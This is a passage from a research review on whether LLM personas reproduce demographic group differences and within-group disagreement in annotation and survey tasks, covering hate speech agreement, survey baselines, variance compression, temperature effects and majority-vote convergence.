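| Intimacy, women − men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

By this measure, the personas look better than the changes in fit suggest. Seven of the nine human differences are larger than 0.01, and the instruction-tuned models get the direction right in five of those. Twice they come within 0.005 of the human figure. But they reverse the difference between Black and White annotators on politeness, and they produce a difference between men and women on offensiveness that the human annotators don't show. The base models' figure for the difference between Black and White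 annotators is almost exactly right on offensiveness but too low on intimacy. These figures are averages over many texts, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that a persona and the group object to the same comments.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is a likely source of the uneven effects, since each base model improved or worsened more evenly across groups than its tuned version. The comparison is fair because the base and tuned models have the same families and sizes. But part of the contrast on offensiveness arises because the base models' ratings were too high. Personas mostly lowered them, which would have improved the fit even if the personas had carried no information about groups.

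*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier negative result on the same offensiveness and politeness data. The study tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured the gap between a model's single rating and a group's average rating of the same text. When the prompt specified no identity, the models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators on both tasks. Naming a race helped GPT-3.5 predict Black participants' offensiveness ratings and made no difference to GPT-4, but it increased both models' errors on Black participants' politeness ratings.

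Some of the apparent closeness to White annotators may arise because more of them rated each item. Suppose individual ratings vary around their group's true average with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even an unbiased model that predicted that average perfectly would miss the mean of six White raters by about 0.33 points and the rating of a single Black rater by about 0.80. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of annotators, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups held for the instruction-tuned models. Refusals also complicate the earlier study, in which GPT-3.5 and one other model family often declined to rate offensiveness, particularly when the prompt named a group such as Black people.

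### Disagreement over hate speech

It is hard to tell from average ratings whether two groups disagree on the same comments. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) measured this disagreement directly, using a public dataset of nearly 40,000 social media comments. They dropped the "unsure" labels, leaving "hate" and "no hate", and compared five pairs of groups. For human annotators, they calculated Cohen's kappa between the two groups' majority labels. For models, they told each of three small open-weight models to adopt one identity and then the other, and calculated kappa between the two personas' labels.

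The aim in this comparison is for the personas' kappa to match the human figure, since a higher kappa means that the personas disagree too little and a lower one means that they disagree too much.

| Pair | People | Llama 3.1 | Nemo | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1, predicting the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| White, Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
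| Christian, atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Liberal, conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Straight, gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 exaggerated the disagreement between every pair of groups. Nemo, a model from Mistral AI and NVIDIA, came close to the human figure for four of the five pairs, but its liberal and conservative personas disagreed far more than real liberals and conservatives. The politics and sexuality pairs are based on only about 100 comments each.

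Nemo's male and female personas agreed with each other about as often as men and women do, but their labels had almost nothing to do with which comments people found hateful. Piot and Parapar also compared each persona's labels with the majority vote of the opposite human group. For Nemo, kappa was between −0.10 and −0.02, no better than chance, although the human groups agreed well with each other. Without a persona, Nemo's labels agreed moderately with the human majority. Matching how often people disagree is of little use unless the personas also disagree about the comments that people disagree about.

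Piot and Parapar's second test measured whether judgements change when a comment targets the annotator's own group. They calculated how well each group agreed with everyone else on comments about that group and subtracted its agreement on all other comments. The difference was +0.195 for Black annotators and +0.207 for gay annotators, so outsiders agreed with them more when the comment targeted their group. Agreement fell by between 0.15 and 0.21 for men, women and White annotators. It also rose for Llama 3.1's Black (+0.080) and gay (+0.329) personas, but the model's White persona changed in the opposite direction to White annotators. Nemo and Qwen 3 showed little change, and their agreement with people was already close to zero.

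Piot and Parapar call this measure in-group sensitivity, a name that can mislead. If women labelled many more comments about women as hateful than other annotators did, they would be more sensitive in the ordinary sense, and their agreement with others would fall. The measure shows whether a model reproduces changes in agreement, not who judges more harshly.

In the third test, personas predicted another group's view instead of giving their own. A male persona, for example, was asked whether women would consider a comment hate speech. This helped Llama 3.1 considerably. Its female persona's kappa with men's majority vote was 0.03 when it labelled comments for itself and 0.43 when it predicted what men would say. The White persona's agreement with Black annotators rose from 0.17 to 0.47. Agreement barely improved when liberal personas predicted conservatives' views or straight personas predicted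 gay people's views. The other two models did not benefit consistently.

Most of that improvement was not specific to the target group. In the pairings where Llama 3.1 gained most, its agreement with the majority of all annotators rose 72% to 96% as much as its agreement with the target group. The new question seems mainly to have made the model a better judge of what people in general call hate speech. It also raised agreement between simulated men and women too far, from a kappa of 0.26 to 0.86, past the human figure of 0.65. Piot and Parapar warn that agreement above the human level may mean the model has flattened real differences. A researcher who wants a single label per comment may still prefer this prompt, but it would be a poor choice for studying how men and women differ.

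### Comparison with the survey average

Surveys offer larger groups than annotation datasets, so they provide a more reliable human baseline. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer questions from ten US and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The questions covered seven areas, including health, crime, politics and technology use. Assigning every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the personas' answers. The personas were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other groups.

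A model can have a larger error than the survey average and still reproduce the differences between groups, if it is off by the same amount for every group. Predicting the survey average for every group gives an error of d, the group's real difference from that average. If a group is 3 percentage points above the average and the model is 10 points too high for everyone, the average is off by 3 points and the model by 10, even if the model reproduces the 3-point difference exactly. However, Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. A common offset can't explain that, because it would leave the order of the groups unchanged.

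Researchers who already have human answers to a question, even without knowing who gave them, would on average describe the demographic groups better with the survey average than with personas. Researchers with no human answers cannot compute that average, but might still learn something from personas.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, made a similar comparison for individuals. They built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, and tested it on people whose answers were not used to build it. On ten questions from the US General Social Survey, the table matched 59% of individual answers, and the four models they tested matched between 50% and 59%. On 16 questions about values from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the table matched 39%, and the models matched between 17% and 25% when they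 gave a single answer. The table also did better on scores that gave partial credit for near misses.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The most favourable evidence comes from *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a study of workplace attitudes. It used a questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in 2020, with 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work, grouped into 12 scales. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, gender, role, education and sector. They then changed one field, for instance from manager to non-manager, and had the model fill in the questionnaire again.

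Comparing two versions of one profile cancels any offset they share, which isolates the effect of the changed attribute. The table gives the average change across models and scales, in standard deviations of the human answers.

| Changed attribute | Shift in the models | Difference among employees |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | no significant difference |

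The models moved in the same direction as humans in 99.6% of cases for role and 99.8% for education. These results are much better than those for offensiveness or politeness, and they show that personas can reproduce the direction and approximate size of a group difference.

The match on role is stronger than the match on education. The human figure for education depends on just 15 employees with secondary education, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. With a group that small, chance alone would produce a difference averaging at least 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The true difference could be well below 0.44, in which case the models' 0.33 might exaggerate it.

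The two columns are also not directly comparable. The human figure for role compares all managers with all other employees, who may also differ in age, education and years of service, while the model's figure holds those details fixed. If part of the human difference is due to age or education, a faithful change of role alone should produce a smaller shift than 0.46. The models also varied widely, with average shifts for role ranging from 0.18 to 0.98. On self-rated contextual performance, which covers work beyond a person's core tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite moved by 1.38 standard deviations where the human difference was 0.64. A researcher normally uses one model, so can't rely on a result that holds on average across 37.

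Even with realistic shifts, the models did no better overall than a simple statistical method. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the human data. The score combined the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, the consistency of the scales, one known causal pathway and the group differences. Their main statistical baseline was a Gaussian copula, which generates answers that match a human sample's distribution for each question and correlations between questions. It was fitted only to the 163 employees outside the test group and scored 0.824. The best of the 37 models scored 0.814, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886.

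This copula used no demographic information, and on group differences alone, the best-ranked model beat it, 0.52 to 0.38. A second version used the same profile fields as the models and estimated from human data how each field shifts the answers. It scored 0.77 on group differences in cross-validation. The copulas have an advantage because they are fitted to other employees' answers to the same questionnaire, while the models receive only a profile. Comparing them with the models shows what a researcher gives up by using personas when a few hundred human answers are available.

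The setting may also suit the models better than annotation would, because employees reported attitudes to their own work, whereas annotators judge somebody else's text. Management role also has a well-known connection with engagement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that role may have had a large effect because the literature often discusses it, though they did not test this.

### Why some studies find exaggeration and others compression

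Published results conflict on whether models generally exaggerate or understate differences between demographic groups. Smith's Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), finds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate them, while *Necessary for What?* (2026) finds that models make groups look more alike than they are. Chen and colleagues report simulated gaps between groups that were two to four times their real size.

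Some of this conflict comes from the measure. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the variance in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

In the US survey, people's political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in their confidence in banks. In the models' answers, this share (η²) reached 67%. That case is extreme. The median excess on the US questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. But η² can rise without any change in the gap between groups if answers vary less within each group. Suppose two equally large groups average 2.9 and 3.1 on some scale. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, η² is 1%. If a model gives the same two averages but a standard deviation of only 0.2, η² is 20%.

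Too little variation within groups also inflates gaps measured as percentages of people. In the same example, assuming bell-shaped distributions, 46% of one real group and 54% of the other are above 3, a gap of 8 percentage points. In the model's version, the figures are 31% and 69%, a gap of 38 points, although a comparison of average ratings would show no exaggeration. Chen and colleagues compared the share of each group at the high end of the scale, so too little variation within groups could account for part of the inflation they found.

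In the employee survey, the change of role moved answers by 0.49 human standard deviations. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead divided the shifts by how much they varied across profiles, the effect was 1.07. This second figure is large because the models reacted to the new role in much the same way for every profile, so it is not comparable with the human difference of 0.46.

The effect of a persona also varies by attribute. Political labels produced some of the largest exaggerations, both in answers about confidence in banks and in Nemo's liberal and conservative personas. Gender had little effect on the employee questionnaire, but it changed the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings even though men and women had rated the comments almost identically. How strongly a model reacts to an attribute seems to depend on what it associates with that attribute for the question, which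 may not match how much real groups differ.

The effect of topic is less clear. Ratto found that models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and that on certain questions they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience. *Necessary for What?* reports nearly the opposite, with models keeping differences in circumstances and flattening or reversing differences in attitudes. The two studies used different surveys and models, so neither pattern will necessarily hold for a new topic. Averaging over many questions can hide these errors, because exaggerated differences on some questions and missing differences on others may cancel out and leave an average close to the human one.

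Exaggeration and compression can also have the same cause. Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one or two answers. A weak demographic cue then leaves the most likely answer unchanged, so the group looks like everyone else, while a strong cue can change it for nearly the whole group. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), where adding demographics to the prompt changed the answers to most questions from the US part of the World Values Survey only slightly, and the answers to a few much more.

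Finally, models differ from one another. Llama 3.1 exaggerated the disagreement between men and women over hate speech, while Nemo matched it on the same comments. Ratto also found that models misrepresented the same group differently on the same question. A validation result for one model therefore doesn't carry over to its replacement, even if the personas, prompt and items stay the same.

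## Whether personas reproduce disagreement within a group

Members of one demographic group often disagree about whether a comment is offensive. A set of personas can miss most of that disagreement and still match the group's average rating. In this invented example, two groups of 100 people rate one comment from 1 to 5, and a model simulates each group with 100 calls. The columns headed 1 to 5 show how many people or model calls gave each rating.

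| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, people | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| Group A, personas | 0 | 3 | 94 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| Group B, people | 5 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 4.0 | 1.40 |
| Group B, personas | 0 | 0 | 3 | 94 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.06 |

The personas reproduce both groups' average ratings exactly, and so the one-point difference between them. But the average variance within a group is 0.06 instead of 1.70, so about 96% of the disagreement is missing. One in five people in group A found the comment very offensive, but none of the group's personas did. If we pick one person from each group at random, the person from group A gives the higher rating 20% of the time. With personas this happens less than 0.1% of the time, so the two groups' ratings seem to hardly overlap.

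### How a group becomes its typical member

Disagreement within a group has two parts:

variance within a group = variance between members' usual answers + average variance in a member's repeated answers

A member's usual answer is the average of the answers they would give if asked the same question many times. People's usual answers differ a lot. In the survey data from Ahn and colleagues, stable reactions to particular questions accounted for more of the variation than noise did.

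Simulated people with identical profiles all have the same most likely answer. A researcher who wants ten 62-year-old Black women with college degrees sends the same prompt ten times. All ten answers come from one probability distribution, so any disagreement among them is noise. Varying the women's income or politics would make the prompts differ, but demographic attributes explain only about 3% of the variance in a typical annotation dataset. Even a model that used them faithfully would reproduce little of the group's disagreement.

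The noise is often small too. Chen and colleagues sent each prompt twice at a temperature of 1. On the US questions, the second call changed only 1.1% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and 2.6% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the same demographics differ far more. The best statistical model that Chen and colleagues fitted to the same attributes predicted 62% of individual answers, and the other 38% differed from the prediction. A better statistical model might reduce that 38%, but probably not to near 3%.

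When a model nearly always returns the most likely answer for a profile, a narrow majority becomes nearly unanimous. If 55% of a group would call a comment offensive, nearly every persona in the group does so, and the simulated labels largely omit the view of the other 45%.

### Evidence from surveys

This concern dates to early work on silicon samples. Chen and colleagues credit Bisbee and colleagues (2024) with showing that simulated survey answers can misrepresent the variation in a population and its subgroups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, warned that models standing in for human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups. "Flatten" can mean making different groups look alike or making the members of one group look alike. The personas in the example above erased the disagreement within each group but kept the whole difference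 between the groups.

Chen and colleagues found two failures in both of their surveys and all four models. Both are to be expected if each persona answers as its group's typical member would. The models predicted individuals no better than the demographic lookup table, which does much the same thing as a model that returns the typical answer for each profile. The models also overstated how much demographics determine answers, as happens when the members of each group give nearly the same answer.

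For example, political views explained about 10% of the variance in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variance in the models' answers. If the models' answers varied as much overall as people's did, the variance within political groups would be only 34% to 44% of the human figure. The pattern also held under a measure that treats answers as unordered categories, so it doesn't depend on how the researchers numbered the options. More capable models did not do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the role of demographics more than Haiku 4.5 did in both surveys.

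Asking for probabilities instead of single answers brought the overall distribution much closer to the human one. Chen and colleagues asked for either a single answer or the probability of each option, then compared the pooled results with the human distribution on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On the US questions, single answers scored between 0.06 and 0.09, and probabilities scored between 0.01 and 0.02. Yet demographics still explained too much of the variance. If the total spread is right but too much of it lies between groups, the spread within groups must be too small. On the median US question, the share explained by demographics was too large by at most about 10 percentage points, so the loss of spread within groups would usually be modest, but a close match for the whole population can't rule out a severe loss on particular questions.

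When simulated groups are too uniform, small real differences between groups can look enormous. One question in the World Values Survey asks whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure everyone is provided for. The share of people at the high end of the scale differed between education levels by less than 5 percentage points in the survey and by 74 points in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Uniformity alone wouldn't explain those errors, because if the group averages are correct, reducing the variation within each group mostly leaves the groups in the right order. Some of the errors may be due to chance, since the researchers simulated only about 100 people per question.

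Pew Research Center tested digital twins, which are simulated versions of particular individuals. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In the accompanying comparison with real polls, Smith reports that the simulated respondents gave some answers almost unanimously and exaggerated differences between groups. These two errors can hardly occur on the same question, because if 95% of all respondents give one answer, two equally large groups can differ by at most 10 percentage points. An almost unanimous answer leaves little disagreement within or between groups. Members of each group can also nearly agree with one another when the difference between groups is exaggerated.

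More personal detail doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 19 preregistered studies, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared members of a representative US panel with digital twins built from rich data about each person. The twins reproduced individual answers with 75% accuracy, but their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, and personas based on demographics alone were just as accurate. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because giving everyone the typical answer is often right or nearly right, but doesn't distinguish people above the average from those below it.

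This problem is worst for people who are unusual for their group. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on policy questions from a large US election survey and found that accuracy fell sharply for less common groups such as Black Republicans. If a model answers as the typical Black voter or the typical Republican, it will often be wrong about someone who is both.

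The most direct measurements of spread within groups come from Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people who had answered one of three US surveys. In one, a panel of 622 crowdworkers answered 14 questions on subjects such as climate policy and veterans' care. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey about federal spending. The table shows the simulated figures as multiples of the human ones, so 1 is a perfect match.

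| Model and survey | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, crowdworkers | 1.84 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| Qwen 3.8, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.36 |
| Qwen 3.8, federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 1.58 |
| Gemma 4, crowdworkers | 1.76 | 0.56 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.23 |
| Gemma 4, federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 2.04 |
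| GPT-6.1 Sol, crowdworkers | 2.23 | 0.41 | 4.65 |

Spread here means the standard deviation. Two samples of real people differed by no more than 4% on this measure, so chance can't explain the shortfall. GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's model in the test, did worst on all three measures, although it is the most capable of the three models. If the standard deviation is 0.41 times the human figure, the variance is 0.17 times the human variance. The number of participants needed to detect a given effect is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who used these personas to plan a study of one party's supporters would recruit about a sixth of the people required.

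The last column shows that the personas were also too consistent across issues. They mostly followed the party line on everything, so knowing one of their opinions made it too easy to predict the rest. Real people's views on climate policy are only loosely related to their views on veterans' care, and many hold a mixture that fits neither party.

Uniformity also appears outside political questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a compressed response scale in their workplace questionnaire, and the middle categories disappeared in the image study by da Silva and colleagues. But models can also err in the opposite direction. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a simulation that pulled every party group towards an even split. On a yes-or-no question, an even split is the most disagreement a group can have, so these personas would have disagreed too much.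 Verasight is a survey company, so it has a commercial interest in how simulated respondents compare with human ones.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't create different people

Raising the temperature, the simplest way to get more varied answers, widens the distribution behind each profile, but every call with that profile still draws from the same distribution. Members who share a profile therefore still have the same usual answer, with more noise around it.

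Suppose half of a group objects to profanity and two comments both contain it. The same half objects to both comments, and the other half objects to neither. Now suppose a model simulates this group with independent calls that each have a 50% chance of objecting. About half of the personas object to each comment, as in the real group, but no faction consistently objects to profanity. About a quarter of the personas object to both comments, a quarter object to neither, and half object to just one, which no real member does. If the researcher asks again, about half of the personas change their answer to any given comment.

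Even the tally is often wrong, because changing the temperature never changes which options are more probable than others. Of the ten women over sixty in the earlier example, four rated a comment 1, three rated it 4 and three rated it 5. Suppose a model gives ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%. At a temperature of 3, these become 36%, 28%, 18%, 10% and 7%. Ratings of 2 and 3, which none of the women chose, make up nearly half of the model's answers. Ratings of 4 and 5 made up 60% of the women's answers but can never make up more than 40% of the model's, however high the temperature.

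Bang and colleagues tested this using a survey that most of the crowdworkers had answered twice, ten days apart, which provides a measure of how consistently real people answer. The table gives results for Qwen on that survey, again as multiples of the human figures. Before measuring, the researchers adjusted the simulated answers so that the totals within each party matched those of a human sample.

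| | Consistency when asked again | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Higher temperature | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Invented life story | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Demographic personas, lower temperature | 0.94 | 1.66 |

Random answering pulls every correlation towards zero, so it brings correlations that are too high closer to the human level. The fall to about the human level in the last column is therefore not enough to show that instructions and life stories work. When the researchers lowered the temperature until the personas answered about as consistently as people, the correlations rose again, to 1.59 times the human level with the instruction and 1.65 times with the life stories. Real people moved from one side of an issue to the other in 8.1% of cases over the ten days, while Qwen's personas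 did so in 15% to 18% of cases. A study that tracked these personas over time would therefore record random variation as changes of opinion.

This also makes Qwen's results on spread look less favourable. Its spread within parties was between 83% and 91% of the human figure, much closer than Gemma's, but a good part of that spread came from personas contradicting themselves. The Claude models in the study by Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem and almost never changed an answer. Simulated people with the same profile did not have lasting differences of opinion in either case.

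A researcher who only wants a group's label distribution on a single comment does not need to know whether the minority votes come from stable dissenters or from noise, as long as the shares are right. The distinction matters a great deal for finding the comments that divide a group, or for training a model on the labels of individual annotators.

### More varied descriptions

A researcher can instead give each persona a different description. Fröhling and colleagues drew 1,000 descriptions from Persona Hub, a collection that language models produced by guessing who might read or write a given web page. One describes a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who has Sunday barbecues with her neighbours, and another a project manager who is sceptical about a software technique. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, labelled each of 571 posts as toxic or not toxic once for each description, and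 then another 1,000 times without a persona.

Fröhling and colleagues scored each run by its macro F1 against the human majority label. The scores varied significantly more with personas than without. To check whether the extra variation was noise, the researchers picked 30 personas with high, middling and low scores and ran each of them 30 more times. The personas ranked in almost the same order. Varied descriptions therefore produce lasting differences between simulated annotators, which temperature can't do.

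Comparing runs with and without personas shows that personas increased the spread, but not whether the added spread resembles human disagreement. Macro F1 is also an indirect measure of disagreement, because two personas can get the same score while making mistakes on entirely different posts. Some of the extra variation came from personas that made the labels worse, since Mistral generally agreed better with the human majority without a persona.

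The effects of particular traits also differed between the models. Critical or sceptical personas agreed relatively well with the human majority under Qwen, while personas that opposed something agreed relatively poorly under Mistral. If a trait has opposite effects in two models, at least one of them must misrepresent how that trait affects people.

Individual posts provide better evidence that personas reproduce a human pattern. Fröhling and colleagues inserted the word "black" or "conservative" into otherwise neutral persona descriptions. Across posts written in African-American English, Qwen's average toxicity ratings were nearly the same for both (3.39 and 3.43 out of 5). But on a greeting that used a reclaimed slur, the Black personas' average was 2.31 points lower than the conservative personas'. This matches the direction of human disagreement, since more conservative raters tend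 to find such posts more racist. Varied personas can therefore disagree about posts that people also disagree about, though the study did not test whether the size of the disagreement matches.

### Adding hidden attitudes

Bang and colleagues propose describing differences that bear directly on the questions. Their latent-predisposition personas start with demographics, party and ideology, and add three randomly drawn traits:

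- how closely the person follows politics (25% high, 35% medium, 40% low);
- how important each of six values is to them, such as tradition or security;
- where they depart from the usual views of people who share their politics.

A prompt might describe a liberal Democrat who rarely follows politics, cares a lot about thinking for himself, and is somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people who share his politics. Personas with high engagement never depart from the usual views, those with medium engagement do so on about half the issues, and those with low engagement on about four fifths. This follows political science research that found consistent ideology mostly among people who follow politics closely.

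A persona keeps these traits for every question and every call, so two Democrats with the same demographics have lasting differences. Bang and colleagues then lower the temperature to make the answers consistent and adjust each party's totals to match a human survey.

On the crowdworker survey, Qwen's personas were 95% as consistent as people, and their views on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as correlated. The personas changed sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the 8.1% for people. To compare the whole pattern of opinions, Bang and colleagues added up the squared differences between simulated and human correlations for all 91 pairs of questions and took the square root. The result was 1.68, so a correlation was typically off by about 0.18. Demographic personas at a similar level of consistency scored 2.54, or about 0.27 per pair. Two human samples differed by 1.10, or about 0.12 per pair,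 so the new personas closed roughly 60% of the gap between demographic personas and a second human sample.

The content of the added text mattered. Replacing the attitudes with hobbies and daily routines in the same format raised the error to 2.10. Many Persona Hub descriptions centre on a job or a hobby, so they may well produce lasting differences that have little to do with those among real annotators.

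The spread within each party matches the human figure on each question only because the adjustment forces it to. The adjustment requires human answers to the same questions, broken down by party. It alone doesn't reproduce the human pattern across questions, since demographic personas given the same adjustment still had correlations between unrelated issues that were 1.21 times the human level for Qwen and 2.03 times for Gemma.

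Results varied by model. Gemma's new personas were too stable, changing sides in only 0.4% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities aren't available, so the researchers couldn't make its answers more consistent in the same way. With party totals matched, telling the model that people often hold mixed views gave a smaller error (1.91) than the hidden attitudes did (2.22).

The hidden attitudes are also random. They can give a simulated party a realistic number of dissenters, but they contain no information about which real Democrats dissent, and Bang and colleagues do not aim to match individuals. All three surveys were about US politics, where party is the main dividing line and a researcher can list the issues in advance. The list matters because a departure stated for one issue did not carry over to issues missing from the prompt. Simulated annotators of offensive comments might need traits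 such as tolerance for profanity or familiarity with a dialect, and a researcher would have to know which of these divide people before writing the personas.

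## What the most common answer converges to as calls are added

As calls are added, the most common answer converges to the label that is most probable for the model, averaged over the personas. Extra calls make the modal vote more stable because they remove random error, but the label it settles on can still be wrong. This limitation affects the many researchers who use simulated annotators to get one label per item rather than to study how people disagree. They make many calls for each item because they expect the most common answer to be more accurate than a single one.

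### Where the vote settles

Suppose 24 personas label a comment, and each has its own probability of answering "offensive". If the researcher calls each persona equally often, the share of "offensive" votes approaches the average of the 24 probabilities as the number of calls grows. The same is true of every other label, so the most common answer converges to the label with the highest average probability.

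If 12 personas answer "offensive" with probability 0.7 and the other 12 with probability 0.4, the share of "offensive" answers approaches 55% as calls are added, and the label is "offensive". The label depends on the mix of personas. If people like the second group make up three quarters of the population, weighting the votes to match gives 47.5%, and the label becomes "not offensive".

Temperature can change the label too. At a temperature of zero, each persona repeats its most probable answer, so the vote counts those answers instead of averaging the personas' probabilities. Suppose 13 personas would say "offensive" with probability 0.55 at a temperature of 1, and 11 would say it with probability 0.1. The share of "offensive" votes approaches 34% at a temperature of 1 but is 54% at zero.

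How quickly the vote settles depends on d, the gap between the average probabilities of the two leading labels. With two labels and n independent calls:

P(the less probable label leads) ≤ exp(−n d²/2)

This bound can be derived by scoring each call +1 if it gives the more probable label and −1 if it gives the other. The total is nd on average, and the less probable label can lead only if the total falls below zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities with a limited range, the probability of a total this far below its average is at most exp(−(nd)²/2n), which simplifies to the formula above. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with L labels, the chance that the vote misses the most probable one is at most L − 1 times this bound.

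| Probabilities of the two labels | d | Chance that the wrong one leads after 25 calls | Calls that guarantee a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 25% | 0.50 | 0.3% | 24 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.20 | 15% | 150 |
| 55%, 45% | 0.10 | 31% | 600 |
| 51%, 49% | 0.02 | 46% | 14,979 |

"Wrong" here means only that the label isn't the model's most probable one. The bound overstates the number of calls needed, and about 270 are enough in practice for a 55/45 split. But halving the gap d always requires about four times as many calls. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that a number of calls proportional to 1/d² is enough and that substantially fewer can fail.

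When there are many labels, the gap between the top two doesn't alone determine how fast the vote converges. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) uses a sharper bound that depends on both probabilities. Leading labels at 30% and 10% have the same 20-point gap as labels at 60% and 40%, but by this bound the chance of error shrinks 2.7 times as fast per call in the first case. The difference between the two labels' vote counts is less noisy there because fewer votes go to either label.

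A researcher who can read the model's label probabilities can calculate the limit from one call per persona. This works only if the model answers immediately, because otherwise the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, and a single call doesn't give their average.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for adding votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority, and it assumes that:

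- one option is correct, whatever the group decides;
- every voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2;
- voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with every two voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches 1. If p is 0.55, the majority is right 69% of the time with 25 voters, 84% with 101, and 99.9% with 1,001. If p is below 1/2, the probability that the majority is right falls as voters are added and approaches 0.

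When a model labels 70% of comments correctly, that 70% is an average over comments. The model may be right on nearly every call for some comments and wrong on nearly every call for others. A correct first call on a comment is then evidence that the next call will be correct too, so the calls are not independent across the dataset. Repeated calls on a single comment are independent, but p may be below 1/2 for that comment, in which case the condition on p is not met.

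The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It also gives a version of the theorem that accounts for this tension by letting voters share evidence that is sometimes misleading. Under that version, as calls are added in two-label annotation, the average accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of items on which a single call is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which right and wrong are equally likely. Using several different models only partly restores independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent votes.

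The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines define that answer. In descriptive annotation, there may be no fact about whether a comment is offensive, but the theorem can still apply to the factual question of what most members of a population would say, provided the researcher specifies the population before counting simulated votes.

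### A mixed set of items

In this invented dataset, each item has two possible labels. The probability that a call gives the right label is 0.8 for a third of the items, 0.55 for another third, and 0.4 for the rest. The table gives the percentage of items that the modal vote labels correctly.

| Calls per item | 0.8 items | 0.55 items | 0.4 items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 58.3 |
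| 5 | 94.2 | 59.3 | 31.7 | 61.8 |
| 9 | 98.0 | 62.1 | 26.7 | 62.3 |
| 45 | 100.0 | 75.1 | 8.6 | 61.2 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 2.1 | 62.2 |
| 1,001 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 66.6 |

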